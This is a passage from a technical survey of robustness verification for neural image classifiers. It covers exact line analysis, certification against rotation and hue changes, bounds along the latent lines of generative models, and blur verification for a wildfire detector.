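Testing evenly spaced images along the line is simpler, but it can miss a change in the network's answer. For example, the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) turns a sharp edge into the opposite edge. At α = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the "edge" scores are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. All of them exceed the fixed "flat" score of 0.3, so the network appears to classify the whole line as "edge". But it classifies every image with α between 0.35 and 0.65, or 30 percent of the line, as "flat". ExactLine would find this because both hidden units cross zero at α = 1/2, where the "edge" score is 0.

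The label change is correct in this example, since the image halfway along is flat. But the samples would miss a mistake of the same width just as easily. Evenly spaced samples can miss any stretch shorter than the gap between them, and nobody knows in advance how short the stretches are.

Sampling can also distort averages along a line. Integrated gradients is a popular method for estimating how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score. It averages the score's gradient along the line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image being classified. Practitioners approximate this average with samples. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each of ExactLine's pieces, so Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated the average exactly. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual approximation had mean relative errors of 25, 24 and 45 percent, even with the number of samples the method's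 inventors recommend.

### How many pieces a line has

The amount of computation ExactLine needs depends on the number of pieces. With n units in each ReLU layer, the first layer can cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces, and each later layer can cut each existing piece into at most n + 1 smaller ones. After l layers there are at most (n + 1)ˡ pieces, which grows like nˡ when the depth is fixed. For two layers of 100 units, the limit is 10,201 pieces. The same network has 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, but a line can pass through only a tiny fraction of them.

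Most lines have far fewer pieces than the limit, because most units keep the same sign along the whole line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Large ImageNet networks took over an hour, mainly because of their very large max-pooling layers. Storing the internal values at thousands of breakpoints could require hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program splits long lines into parts when memory runs short.

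The next table covers the three CIFAR-10 networks from the integrated-gradients experiment. The piece counts are averages over lines from a black image to a test image, excluding images on which a sampling method needed more than 1,000 samples. The times come from *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which describes a later tool built on the same algorithm.

| Convolutional network | Mean pieces per line | Time for 100 lines | Time per line |
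|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 20.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Medium | 3,579 | 183.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Big | 14,065 | 615.5 s | 6.2 s |

These lines contain every darker version of the photograph, from the original down to black. Analyzing each line takes about six seconds for the largest of the three networks, so all 10,000 test images would take roughly 17 hours on one desktop computer. The box verifiers in the previous section often had time limits of several minutes or more per image. When a line has too many pieces to analyze exactly, a verifier can merge some of them into boxes, which gives a looser answer.

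Checking a single line is fast, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also suggest that a verifier check a few lines through a box for counterexamples before starting a slow complete search. A counterexample on any of these lines would show that the classifier is not robust in the box.

### Lines around test images

Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to examine the regions around MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They wanted to test Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which assumes that a network is close to linear around each image. In its strict form, this assumption means that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same affine piece of the network.

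For each image, they drew one line to an adversarial version that the network labelled differently and another to a randomly altered version at the same distance. They made the adversarial versions with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They then measured each line's density, which is the number of pieces divided by the length.

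The adversarial lines crossed many pieces, which contradicts the strict assumption. The gradients along the lines also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average, which contradicts even a looser version that allows many pieces as long as the gradient stays roughly the same.

Adversarial lines also tended to be denser than random ones. In one set of networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random density was 1.36 for ordinary training, 1.22 for adversarial training and 0.98 for DiffAI, an early certified training method. The ratios varied widely. For the ordinarily trained network, the lower quartile was 0.99, so the random line was at least as dense in about a quarter of the cases.

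Networks differed more by training method. Along the same change in the input, networks from adversarial training and especially from DiffAI had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones. This fits with what certified training does to box bounds. A breakpoint appears where a unit changes sign, so few breakpoints near an image suggest few of the unstable units that make box bounds loose. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or a third factor causes both.

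The experiment counts pieces and gives no verified fraction. None of its adversarial lines could be robust, because each one ends at an image with a different label by design. The number of pieces is also a poor measure of the margin. A linear classifier has one piece along every line and can still change its label halfway. Even a line with 10,000 pieces is robust if the margin stays positive at every breakpoint. ExactLine already evaluates the network at those points, so a verified fraction for the random lines would have required almost no extra computation.

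### Why the dimension of the region matters

Verification takes more computation over boxes than over lines, and better algorithms for lines are only part of the reason. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification over a box is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed networks with many outputs or many layers.

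Their construction uses the same pair of hidden units as the two-pixel network. It starts from a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node becomes a pixel, and each connection between nodes i and j becomes a pair of units that together compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network multiplies each of these differences by its connection's weight, which may be negative, and outputs the sum. The verifier has to prove that the output is never positive.

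A three-pixel example shows the difficulty:

output = |x1 − x2| + |x1 − x3| − 3|x2 − x3|

Brightening only the second pixel of an evenly grey image by 0.1 gives an output of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Brightening only the third pixel by the same amount also gives −0.2. But brightening only the first pixel gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which violates the property. A verifier that checked only the lines for the second and third pixels would produce two correct certificates and miss the violation.

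In general, the question is whether any way of dividing the pixels into two groups, one brighter than the other, makes the output positive. Three pixels can be divided in three ways, while the 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 greyscale image can be divided in about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ ways. A smaller box doesn't help, because halving every difference halves the output without changing its sign.

The theorem applies to any input region that contains an open set, meaning a small ball around some point. Every box in which all the pixels can vary contains such a ball. The theorem does not cover a line in two or more dimensions, because the line contains no such ball.

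#### The cost as a function of dimension

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, worked out how the cost depends on the input dimension d. For l ReLU layers with at most n units each, listing all the affine pieces of the network and solving a small optimisation problem on each takes time of the order of

n^(l·d)

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The paper writes the exponent as (ℓ − 1)d, because its ℓ also counts the output layer.

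For a line, d is 1, no matter how many pixels the image has. The first layer's input is Q + α(R − Q), so the verifier can rewrite that layer to take only α as input. The formula then becomes nˡ, which grows at the same rate as the limit on the number of ExactLine's pieces. With one hidden layer, doubling the width doubles this value for a line, quadruples it for a plane, and multiplies it by 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, for a box with 1,024 free pixels.

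The formula overestimates the number of cases a verifier would have to check when the network has fewer hidden units than the image has pixels. With 100 hidden units and 1,024 pixels, it gives 10²⁰⁴⁸, but 100 units have only 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is still far too many for a verifier to list.

Froese and colleagues also proved lower bounds that nearly match. The bounds rely on the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption that solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d for networks of any fixed depth, and in proportion to the depth for any fixed input dimension. A better algorithm could reduce the constants in the exponent but not remove either dependence.

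The second lower bound also applies to lines. When the depth has no limit, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. The proof encodes many choices as the digits of one number, as 347 contains 3, 4 and 7. The first layer finds the leading digit with steep step functions, and each following layer subtracts the digit just found and finds the next. The remaining layers check whether the digits solve a logic puzzle. Each extra layer lets the number encode another choice, so the line can have exponentially many pieces.

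These are all worst-case results about networks constructed to be hard. They do not predict how long it will take to certify a particular trained classifier, and branch and bound has already succeeded on many large boxes. On lines, the piece counts in the CIFAR-10 table also show no sign of exponential growth. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite a theorem by Hanin and Rolnick that, for randomly initialised networks, the expected number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of units. Training could change this, but the theorem makes the experimental results less surprising.

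### From lines to planes

SyReNN extends ExactLine to flat two-dimensional regions. An engineer could use such a region to vary an image's brightness and fog at the same time. The tool starts with a polygon and cuts it wherever a unit changes sign, until the network is affine on each part. The correct class then scores highest throughout a part if it scores highest at every corner.

*SyReNN* tests its exact analysis of two-dimensional planes on a five-input aircraft collision-avoidance network, not an image classifier. One plane had 33,200 parts, and the analysis took 10.9 seconds. DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds, took 141.3 seconds on the same plane divided into 10,000 small regions, and its map of the network's decisions was still imprecise. With 625 regions, it took 9.1 seconds but left most of the interesting area undecided.

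Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried regions with more dimensions, but found that keeping track of all their faces took too much computation. The corners of a polygon, listed in order, determine its edges, but Sotoudeh and Thakur knew of no equally compact description for higher-dimensional shapes.

### Repairing a network along fog lines

A line that fails certification also shows exactly where the network goes wrong, so a developer can use it to correct the network. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) repaired an MNIST classifier that read 96.5 percent of clean digits correctly but only about 20 percent of digits with artificial fog. They drew lines from clean digits to foggy versions of the same digits, so that each line contained every intermediate amount of fog. They required the repaired network to give the clean digit's label to every point on each line.

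The two-pixel network illustrates such a repair. On the line from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6), the margin at the far end is 0.3 − h2 = −0.1. Suppose the developer wants the network to output "flat" along the whole line and can change the weight v that multiplies h2 in the "edge" score. The margin at the far end becomes 0.3 − 0.4v, so any v below 0.75 repairs the line. The breakpoint stays at 1/3 because it depends only on the first layer. The repair also affects images off the line. With v = 0.7, the network outputs "flat" for any patch whose second pixel is 0.4 brighter than the first, even if the patch shows a real edge.

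Changing an earlier layer would normally move the breakpoints, and the conditions on the weights would no longer be linear. The repair method avoids this by using two copies of the network. The first determines which units are active, and the developer changes only the second, which computes the scores. The breakpoints then stay fixed, and the scores at each one depend linearly on the weights of any one layer. A linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that makes every breakpoint and endpoint correct, or prove that no such change exists.

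For 100 fog lines, the method had to satisfy conditions at 16,024 points, or about 160 per line. Finding the pieces of all 100 lines took one second, and most of the remaining time went into the linear program. The table compares repairs of two different layers against fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on points sampled from the same lines. The two fine-tuning rows use different learning rates.

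| Network | Repaired lines with a guarantee | Accuracy on other foggy digits | Accuracy on clean digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 19.5% | 96.5% | – |
| Repair of the second layer | 100 of 100 | 62.4% | 94.1% | 656 s |
| Repair of the last layer | 100 of 100 | 65.5% | 90.6% | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, lower rate | none | 79.5% | 93.3% | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | none | 57.2% | 65.1% | 3.1 s |

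All of the repaired lines are verified as robust by construction, since any solution to the linear program must satisfy every condition. Before the repair, at most 20 percent could be verified, because the network classified only 20.0 percent of the foggy endpoints correctly, and a line with a misclassified endpoint can't be robust.

The 100 percent result does not carry over to new digits. The accuracy figures for other foggy digits cover single images, not whole lines. After the last-layer repair, the network misread 34.5 percent of those digits at full fog, so at most 65.5 percent of the lines leading to them can keep the right label throughout.

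Fine-tuning at the lower rate did better on new foggy digits than either repair, and better on clean digits than the last-layer repair. It doesn't guarantee anything about the points between its samples, but an exact check of the finished network could give a guarantee for every line that passes. Finding the pieces of 100 lines takes about a second on a network of this size, so a developer could fine-tune first, check the lines exactly, and use the slower repair only if some fail.

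## Image changes that trace a curve in pixel space

ExactLine can certify a change only if the altered images lie on a straight line between two endpoints. Brightening meets this condition. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking classifiers against realistic changes, models haze by mixing every pixel with a fixed mist colour, which also meets it. Rotation also depends on a single number, the angle, but the images follow a curve through pixel space as the angle grows.

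A row of three pixels is enough to show the difference. Suppose that one bright dot moves from the left pixel to the right one as a parameter α runs from 0 to 1, fading out of each pixel as it fades into the next:

x1 = ReLU(1 − 2α)

x3 = ReLU(2α − 1)

x2 = 1 − x1 − x3

The image starts as (1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0) at α = 1/2 and ends as (0, 0, 1). This path has a corner in the middle. The straight line between the endpoints instead passes through (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two half-bright dots with a gap between them, an image the moving dot never produces.

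### Averages that belong to another class

Suppose a classifier distinguishes one dot from two. Its score for "one dot" is |x1 − x3| + x2, which it can compute with a pair of opposite ReLUs like the one in the two-pixel network. Its score for "two dots" is always 0.5. The margin of "one dot" is 0.5 everywhere on the path, so the classifier is robust to the movement. At (0.5, 0, 0.5) the margin is −0.5, and the classifier correctly outputs "two dots".

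Most fast verifiers can't prove this robustness in one step, because they use convex relaxations, such as boxes or regions described by linear bounds. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so any convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains (0.5, 0, 0.5). The label is different at that point, so no sound verifier can certify the whole set.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for verifiers that use linear bounds. If a single bounding pass certifies a set of images, it also certifies every image in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The pass produces an affine function that never exceeds the margin, and an affine function that is positive at two images is also positive at their average.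 The bound remains valid at the average because the input to each first-layer ReLU lies between its values for the two images, so the lines bounding that ReLU still hold. The same argument applies to each later layer.

For the moving dot, the affine function can be at most −0.5 at (0.5, 0, 0.5). Whatever its slopes, it must therefore be −0.5 or lower at one or both ends of the path, although the true margin at both ends is 0.5.

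Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose pixel-by-pixel average looks like an 8. An ideal classifier would classify the average as an 8, so no single verification pass could certify that it classifies both copies as a 3. Improving the classifier wouldn't fix this, because the failure comes from the verification method.

### Adding the transformation to the network

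Their system, Semantify-NN, puts extra layers in front of the classifier to compute the altered image from the parameter. For the moving dot, these layers compute the three formulas above. The combined network takes α as its only input, so an ordinary box verifier can treat the range from 0 to 1 as a one-dimensional box. ExactLine can also analyze this network. It finds a breakpoint at α = 1/2 and a margin of 0.5 there and at both ends, which certifies the whole path.

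Changes of hue also have an exact description in ReLUs. Semantify-NN measures hue from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel. For a pure, fully saturated colour, the red channel at hue h is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

and the green and blue channels have similar formulas. Red, at hue 0, is (1, 0, 0), and cyan, at hue 3, is (0, 1, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a grey with no hue at all, so hue changes have the same convex-hull problem as the moving dot.

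Mohapatra and colleagues compared the extra layers with a simpler method that computes each pixel's range and certifies the resulting box, which has unequal sides. On a six-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the box method certified an average hue change of about 1.7 degrees on the colour wheel. The extra layers raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the hue range into a few parts raised it to 58. A search over a grid of hue values found label changes at 87 degrees on average, so the best certificates covered about two thirds of that distance.

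### Splitting the range of angles

Rotation is harder because its formula is far from linear. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. To find the weights, Semantify-NN locates the point in the original image that lands on the new pixel. It gives an original pixel at distance d from that point the weight max(0, 1 − d), then divides all the weights by their sum. As the angle changes, each original pixel's weight stays at zero for most of the range, but rises as high as 1 and falls back to zero within a small interval. Two straight lines that bound this spike from above and below are very loose unless they cover only a small range of angles.

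Explicit splitting divides the angles into short intervals and runs a separate bounding pass on each. In the moving-dot example, two passes suffice, one for each half of the path, because both halves are straight and no ReLU's input changes sign within either half. For rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that good results on data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 would need about 40,000 intervals, which was too many to compute.

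They therefore introduced implicit splitting, which divides an interval into parts but still uses only one pass. It calculates the range of each unit's input separately on each part, where the formula for rotation is closer to linear, and then merges these ranges into one. The verifier uses the merged range to draw a single pair of lines around each ReLU. This gives tighter bounds with little extra computation. However, all the parts share one set of lines, so the convex-hull theorem still applies and no amount of implicit splitting can certify the whole path of the moving dot.

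Combining the two kinds of splitting works much better than implicit splitting alone. The next table gives average angles in degrees over 200 random test images. GTSRB is a data set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the results of an attack that tried a grid of angles, so it is an upper limit on the safe angle.

| Network | One pass, no splitting | One pass, 10 implicit parts | Intervals of 0.5°, 100 implicit parts each | Grid attack |
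|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

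Certifying 46 degrees of rotation in half-degree steps takes about 92 passes. Explicit splitting alone would need about 9,200 passes to reach the same fineness. On CIFAR-10, there is still a gap of around 20 degrees between the rotations that can be certified and those where attacks succeed, and nobody knows how much of that gap is safe.

The MNIST network adversarially trained on attacks inside pixel boxes was slightly easier to fool by rotation than the ordinary network, with a grid-attack average of 46.02 degrees against 51.42. However, the verifier came within about half a degree of the 46.02-degree average. This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that training on box attacks can make bounds tighter without making the network more robust to rotation.

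A smaller experiment, using ten images and a three-layer MNIST network, varied the interval size and the number of implicit parts. The entries are again average certified angles in degrees.

| Interval size | 1 part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.12 | 50.24 |
| 0.5° | 0.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1.0° | 0.0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| 2.0° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
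| 3.0° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Wider intervals need more implicit parts, and at some point adding parts stops helping. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that the convex hull may be the reason, since with a wide interval the pass must certify many images that aren't rotations of the digit.

The averages also move in steps of about ten degrees, probably because each covers ten images and individual images jump from almost zero to a search limit of around 100 degrees. An average of 50 would then mean that about five images passed at every angle and the other five at almost none. There may be a similar split in the larger table, so the safe angle of a typical digit might not be close to the 46-degree average. The experiments also tested each image against only one randomly chosen wrong class. Proving that a 3 never becomes a 7 is easier than proving that it never becomes any other digit, so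 the angles for full local robustness are probably smaller.

#### Many proved pieces, few proved images

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) tests robustness to rotation on MNIST digits turned by up to 40 degrees in either direction. It divides this range into 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees and encloses the rotated images in each piece in a box. A digit counts as robust only if the verifier proves every piece. The verifier proved 82.1 percent of the pieces, but all 200 for only 15 percent of the digits.

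On average, 82.1 percent of the range was verified per image, and 15 percent of images were verified over the whole range. If pieces failed independently, almost no image would have had all 200 verified, since 0.821 to the power of 200 is less than 10⁻¹⁷. The failures must therefore cluster on particular images or angles. Images that were not fully verified had about 42 unverified pieces on average, so most of them were not close to full verification.

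The verifier can also save time when many pieces in a row are similar. The paper's method verifies a larger region, called a template, at an intermediate layer of the network. When a later piece falls inside the template at that layer, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with small changes in contrast and brightness, this made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) combined piecewise linear approximation with Lipschitz optimisation, which bounds a function between evaluated points using a limit on how fast it can change.

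### Following the curve through a generator

No simple formula describes how a photograph of a face changes when the person turns their head, but a generative network, such as an autoencoder, can learn such changes from examples. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds an image from the code. The possible codes form the latent space. When a portrait and its mirror image are encoded, points on the straight line between their codes often decode to images of the same head at intermediate angles.

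This line is straight in the latent space, but the decoder bends it into a chain of many short segments in pixel space. The decoder and the classifier together form one ReLU network, so in principle ExactLine can follow the chain through to the scores, but the chain can have too many segments to store. Mirman and colleagues point out that better generators tend to produce more segments, since the chain has to follow the curved set of realistic faces more closely. Enclosing the whole chain in one convex shape brings back the averaging problem, because the shape also contains the average of a left-facing and a right-facing portrait, which isn't a face at any angle.

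The verifier ApproxLine keeps some segments exact and replaces others with boxes. Before each convolutional layer, it goes along each chain with more than 1,000 points and groups neighbouring short segments into a common box. It ends the group at an unusually long segment, because a box around a long diagonal segment would contain many points far from the chain. It then propagates segments through the layer with ExactLine's breakpoint rule and boxes with interval propagation. ApproxLine would give the same result as ExactLine if it never used boxes, and it would be plain interval propagation if it put the whole line in a box at the start.

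#### A worked example with weights

ApproxLine also weights each segment by its share of the original latent line. Mirman and colleagues' bound of 0.6, mentioned in the first section, comes from a chain of five points that enters a small classifier:

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2)

The four segments between them have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. At the next ReLU layer, the first and third segments cross zero halfway along, so each splits into two segments of weight 0.1. The result is a chain of six segments through these points:

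(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2)

The first five segments are short and close together. ApproxLine replaces them with a box that has opposite corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), and gives the box their total weight of 0.6. It leaves the last segment, with weight 0.4, unchanged. Two corners and two endpoints now describe the whole set, instead of the seven points needed for the exact chain.

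An affine layer then computes the two class scores. The correct class scores higher everywhere in the box. The remaining segment contains a point where the correct class scores 2.75 and the other class 3, so it is not entirely safe. Counting only the pieces that are safe throughout gives the lower bound of 0.6.

For an upper bound, ApproxLine counts every piece that contains any safe point. The last segment begins at a corner of the box, where the label is correct, so this simple count gives an upper bound of 1. ApproxLine can do better, because it knows exactly how the weight is spread along a segment. It can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and add only the safe part. It can't do this with a box, since it no longer knows where in the box the original images lie. If e is the total weight of the safe parts of segments, the bounds are

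lower = e + weight of the boxes that are entirely safe

upper = e + weight of the boxes that contain any safe point

The gap between the two bounds is the total weight of the boxes that ApproxLine couldn't prove entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In this example, its only box is entirely safe, so the bounds are equal and the answer is exact despite the relaxation.

These bounds hold with certainty, unlike an estimate from random samples. But they describe a point picked uniformly along the latent line, and equal distances along that line needn't produce equal changes in the image. If the decoder turns the head quickly at first and slowly later, the first half of the line may cover far more than half of the turn. A verified share of 60 percent then doesn't mean that 60 percent of the head angles are safe.

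#### Portraits of celebrities

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676.

They drew latent lines between 100 pairs of matching photographs with the same attributes. For each line and attribute, they bounded the share of the line on which the detector's output stayed the same as at the start, and averaged the bounds. Each method had 60 seconds per pair. A method that ran out of time or memory was assigned the bounds 0 and 1, which are always true and provide no information.

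ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds. It can't have failed completely on any of the 100 pairs, because one such failure would have added 0.01 to that average. An exact analysis often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics processor. The fastest method, which proved nothing, used hybrid zonotopes, convex shapes that keep track of some of the links between units.

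Random sampling often ran out of time. Mirman and colleagues required it to produce an interval no wider than 0.002 with 99.99 percent confidence. This takes about 5,000 decoded images by the usual formulas if all of them keep the attribute, and about 3.8 million if half do.

On a smaller MNIST version of the test, the exact analysis finished but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Two more precise kinds of zonotope, which are convex shapes, again proved nothing, even though memory was not the obstacle.

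A narrow gap between the bounds shows that ApproxLine measured the share precisely, but the share itself could be high or low (0.99 or 0.4, for example).

#### Heads, moustaches and beards

Mirman and colleagues also took one portrait and its mirror image and checked which attributes stayed the same at every point of the head turn between them. They repeated this with four autoencoders, and in the worst case ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same.

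In another test they added a moustache to a portrait. They used the training images to find the latent direction that goes with moustaches, then moved the portrait's code in that direction. ApproxLine proved that the classifier's answers for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole line. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 percent of the line.

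The 32 of 40 are attributes of one portrait, and the 83.5 percent is the verified share of one line for one attribute. None of these figures is a verified fraction of test images, which would require running the same test on many portraits and setting a rule for which attributes must stay stable. If the rule required all 40, this portrait would fail both tests.

The detector may have been right to change its answer for "no beard", because the decoder may have drawn some beard along with the moustache.

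Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) present a later version of the verifier, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. It still tracks non-convex sets and distributions over them, and it gives both all-or-nothing proofs and probability bounds. They say it can certify changes of age and hair colour as well as head turns and moustaches.

### What the latent direction changes

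The moustache test shows why a certificate for a latent direction can be hard to interpret. If ten attributes may change along the line, the detector may be unreliable, or the generator may have changed ten features of the face. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GCERT, a framework intended to remove this ambiguity. Like ApproxLine, GCERT represents a visible change as a direction in a generator's latent space. It also regularises the generator by adding terms to the training loss to give the latent space two properties.

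The first property is independence, which means that moving in one direction changes only one feature. A line in the moustache direction should add a moustache without aging the face or darkening the hair. The other property is continuity, which means that the feature changes gradually, so the line covers the intermediate amounts. If the moustache appeared suddenly halfway along, a certificate for the line would cover faces with a full moustache and faces without one, but no faces with a thin moustache.

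Regularisation makes these properties more likely but does not prove that they hold. The verifier can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same along a direction, but people still have to look at the images to decide whether that direction adds a moustache and changes nothing else.

#### Images the generator never produces

A certificate of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. Even the original photograph may be excluded, because the latent line starts from the decoder's reconstruction, which usually differs slightly from the photograph. In that case, the certificate does not guarantee the photograph's label.

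*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accepts this limitation but argues that the method is still useful. When verification fails, it produces a counterexample image that an engineer can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A distorted image may show that the generator needs more training data for that kind of input. When verification succeeds, the engineer knows the classifier is robust on a large class of inputs.

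The reply about failures is convincing, since people can judge a counterexample by looking at the image. The reply about successes is weaker. If a decoder ignored its input and always returned the same portrait, every latent line would shrink to one image and every classifier would pass, with no counterexample to reveal the problem. A generator that never produces dark or partly hidden faces could also hide a classifier's weaknesses. A successful proof therefore needs separate evidence that the generator covers the changes that matter, such as a comparison of its images with real photographs.

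Another option is to check whether the generator and the classifier agree, without assuming that either is correct. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does this. Its generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. Each specification lets the five inputs vary within small ranges, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

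The choice of generator also limits the choice of verifier, since many generators use smooth functions, which ExactLine and ApproxLine can't handle exactly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* handles smooth functions by abstraction refinement, which starts with a coarse relaxation and tightens it when it is too loose to determine whether the classifier is robust.

### Blur, from fixed kernels to a wildfire detector

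A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a table of weights called a kernel. If the kernel sizes are whole numbers and the weights follow a fixed rule, an image has only finitely many blurred versions. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) verifies robustness to blur by running the classifier on all of them. A 28 by 28 pixel image allows kernels from 2 by 2 to 28 by 28, which gives 27 images to check for each type of filter. Semantify-NN checks shifts by whole pixels in the same way, taking about half a second per MNIST image.

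Enumeration doesn't work when the blur can have any width. A blurred image depends linearly on the kernel's weights, so if the weights move in a straight line, the image does too. But the weights usually don't move in a straight line as the blur gets wider. In Gaussian blur, a common type, the weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the centre are in the ratio 1 : q : q⁴, where q grows with the width.

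Take a row of five pixels with one bright dot in the middle. A wide Gaussian blur with q = 0.9 turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into roughly

(0.16, 0.22, 0.24, 0.22, 0.16)

The average of the sharp and the blurred row is about (0.08, 0.11, 0.62, 0.11, 0.08), a bright dot inside a wide, faint halo. A Gaussian blur that leaves 0.62 in the centre puts only about 0.005 in each outer pixel, so no blur width produces this row. A certificate for the straight line between the sharp and the blurred row would therefore cover rows like this one but miss the blurs of intermediate width.

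A generator can learn the curve instead. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for a network that maps camera images to driving actions. Its framework, SEVIN, learns one latent representation from images of varying brightness and another from images with motion blur. It divides each latent space into flat-sided convex regions and verifies the controller over each region. Brightness and blur don't change what the vehicle should do, so the correct action for a region stays the same.

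*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an industrial system. The Israeli defence company Elbit Systems is considering an airborne platform that detects wildfires with infrared cameras, and researchers at the Hebrew University are helping to verify it. One network picks out suspicious areas. A second receives two small crops of the same area, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

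One property to be verified concerns the strength of the fire signal. Each image is a real background plus a fixed fire pattern multiplied by a number s, which starts at 1. The images form a straight line, so one added affine layer is enough to compute them from s. The verifier tries to prove that the score never falls below its value at s = 1. Existing verifiers solved all of these queries in under five minutes. As in the competition, "solved" can include finding a counterexample, so this result doesn't show that the property held in every case.

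The property is also weaker than true monotonicity, despite its name. A detector with scores of 0.6 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 2 and 0.7 at s = 3 would pass, even though it becomes less confident as the fire grows stronger from s = 2 to s = 3. ExactLine could check true monotonicity on a ReLU network by comparing the scores at neighbouring breakpoints.

Blur matters for this system because a distant, newly lit fire is smaller than one pixel. The camera's optics spread its energy over 5 by 5 pixels, and the spread differs slightly between cameras because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplies a function that takes the fire's position within the central pixel (two numbers) and the width of the blur, and returns the 25 pixel values. Refaeli and colleagues multiply these values by the fire's intensity, which gives four parameters. They want to prove that the score stays at or above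 the alarm threshold for every combination of these parameters within the operating ranges.

The manufacturer's function is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers can't easily handle, so Refaeli and colleagues train a neural network to imitate it and place that network in front of the detector. The combined network has only four inputs, but its queries were much harder than the ones for intensity. One would expect this from the complexity results of Froese and colleagues, since the exponent in their worst-case formula is four times as large for four inputs as for one. The imitation network also adds layers to the detector.

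The objection about generators has a more definite answer here than for faces, because the correct output is known. Laboratory measurements showed that the manufacturer's function has negligible error compared with the sensor's noise. An engineer can check the imitation network against that function at any setting, whereas nobody can check a generated portrait at an angle that no camera recorded. A proof still covers only the patches that the imitation network produces. To extend it to the real camera, the engineer would need to bound the imitation error across the whole operating range, then prove that the score stays above the threshold even when the patch is off by that much.

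## Boxes and lines compared on an Airbus runway classifier

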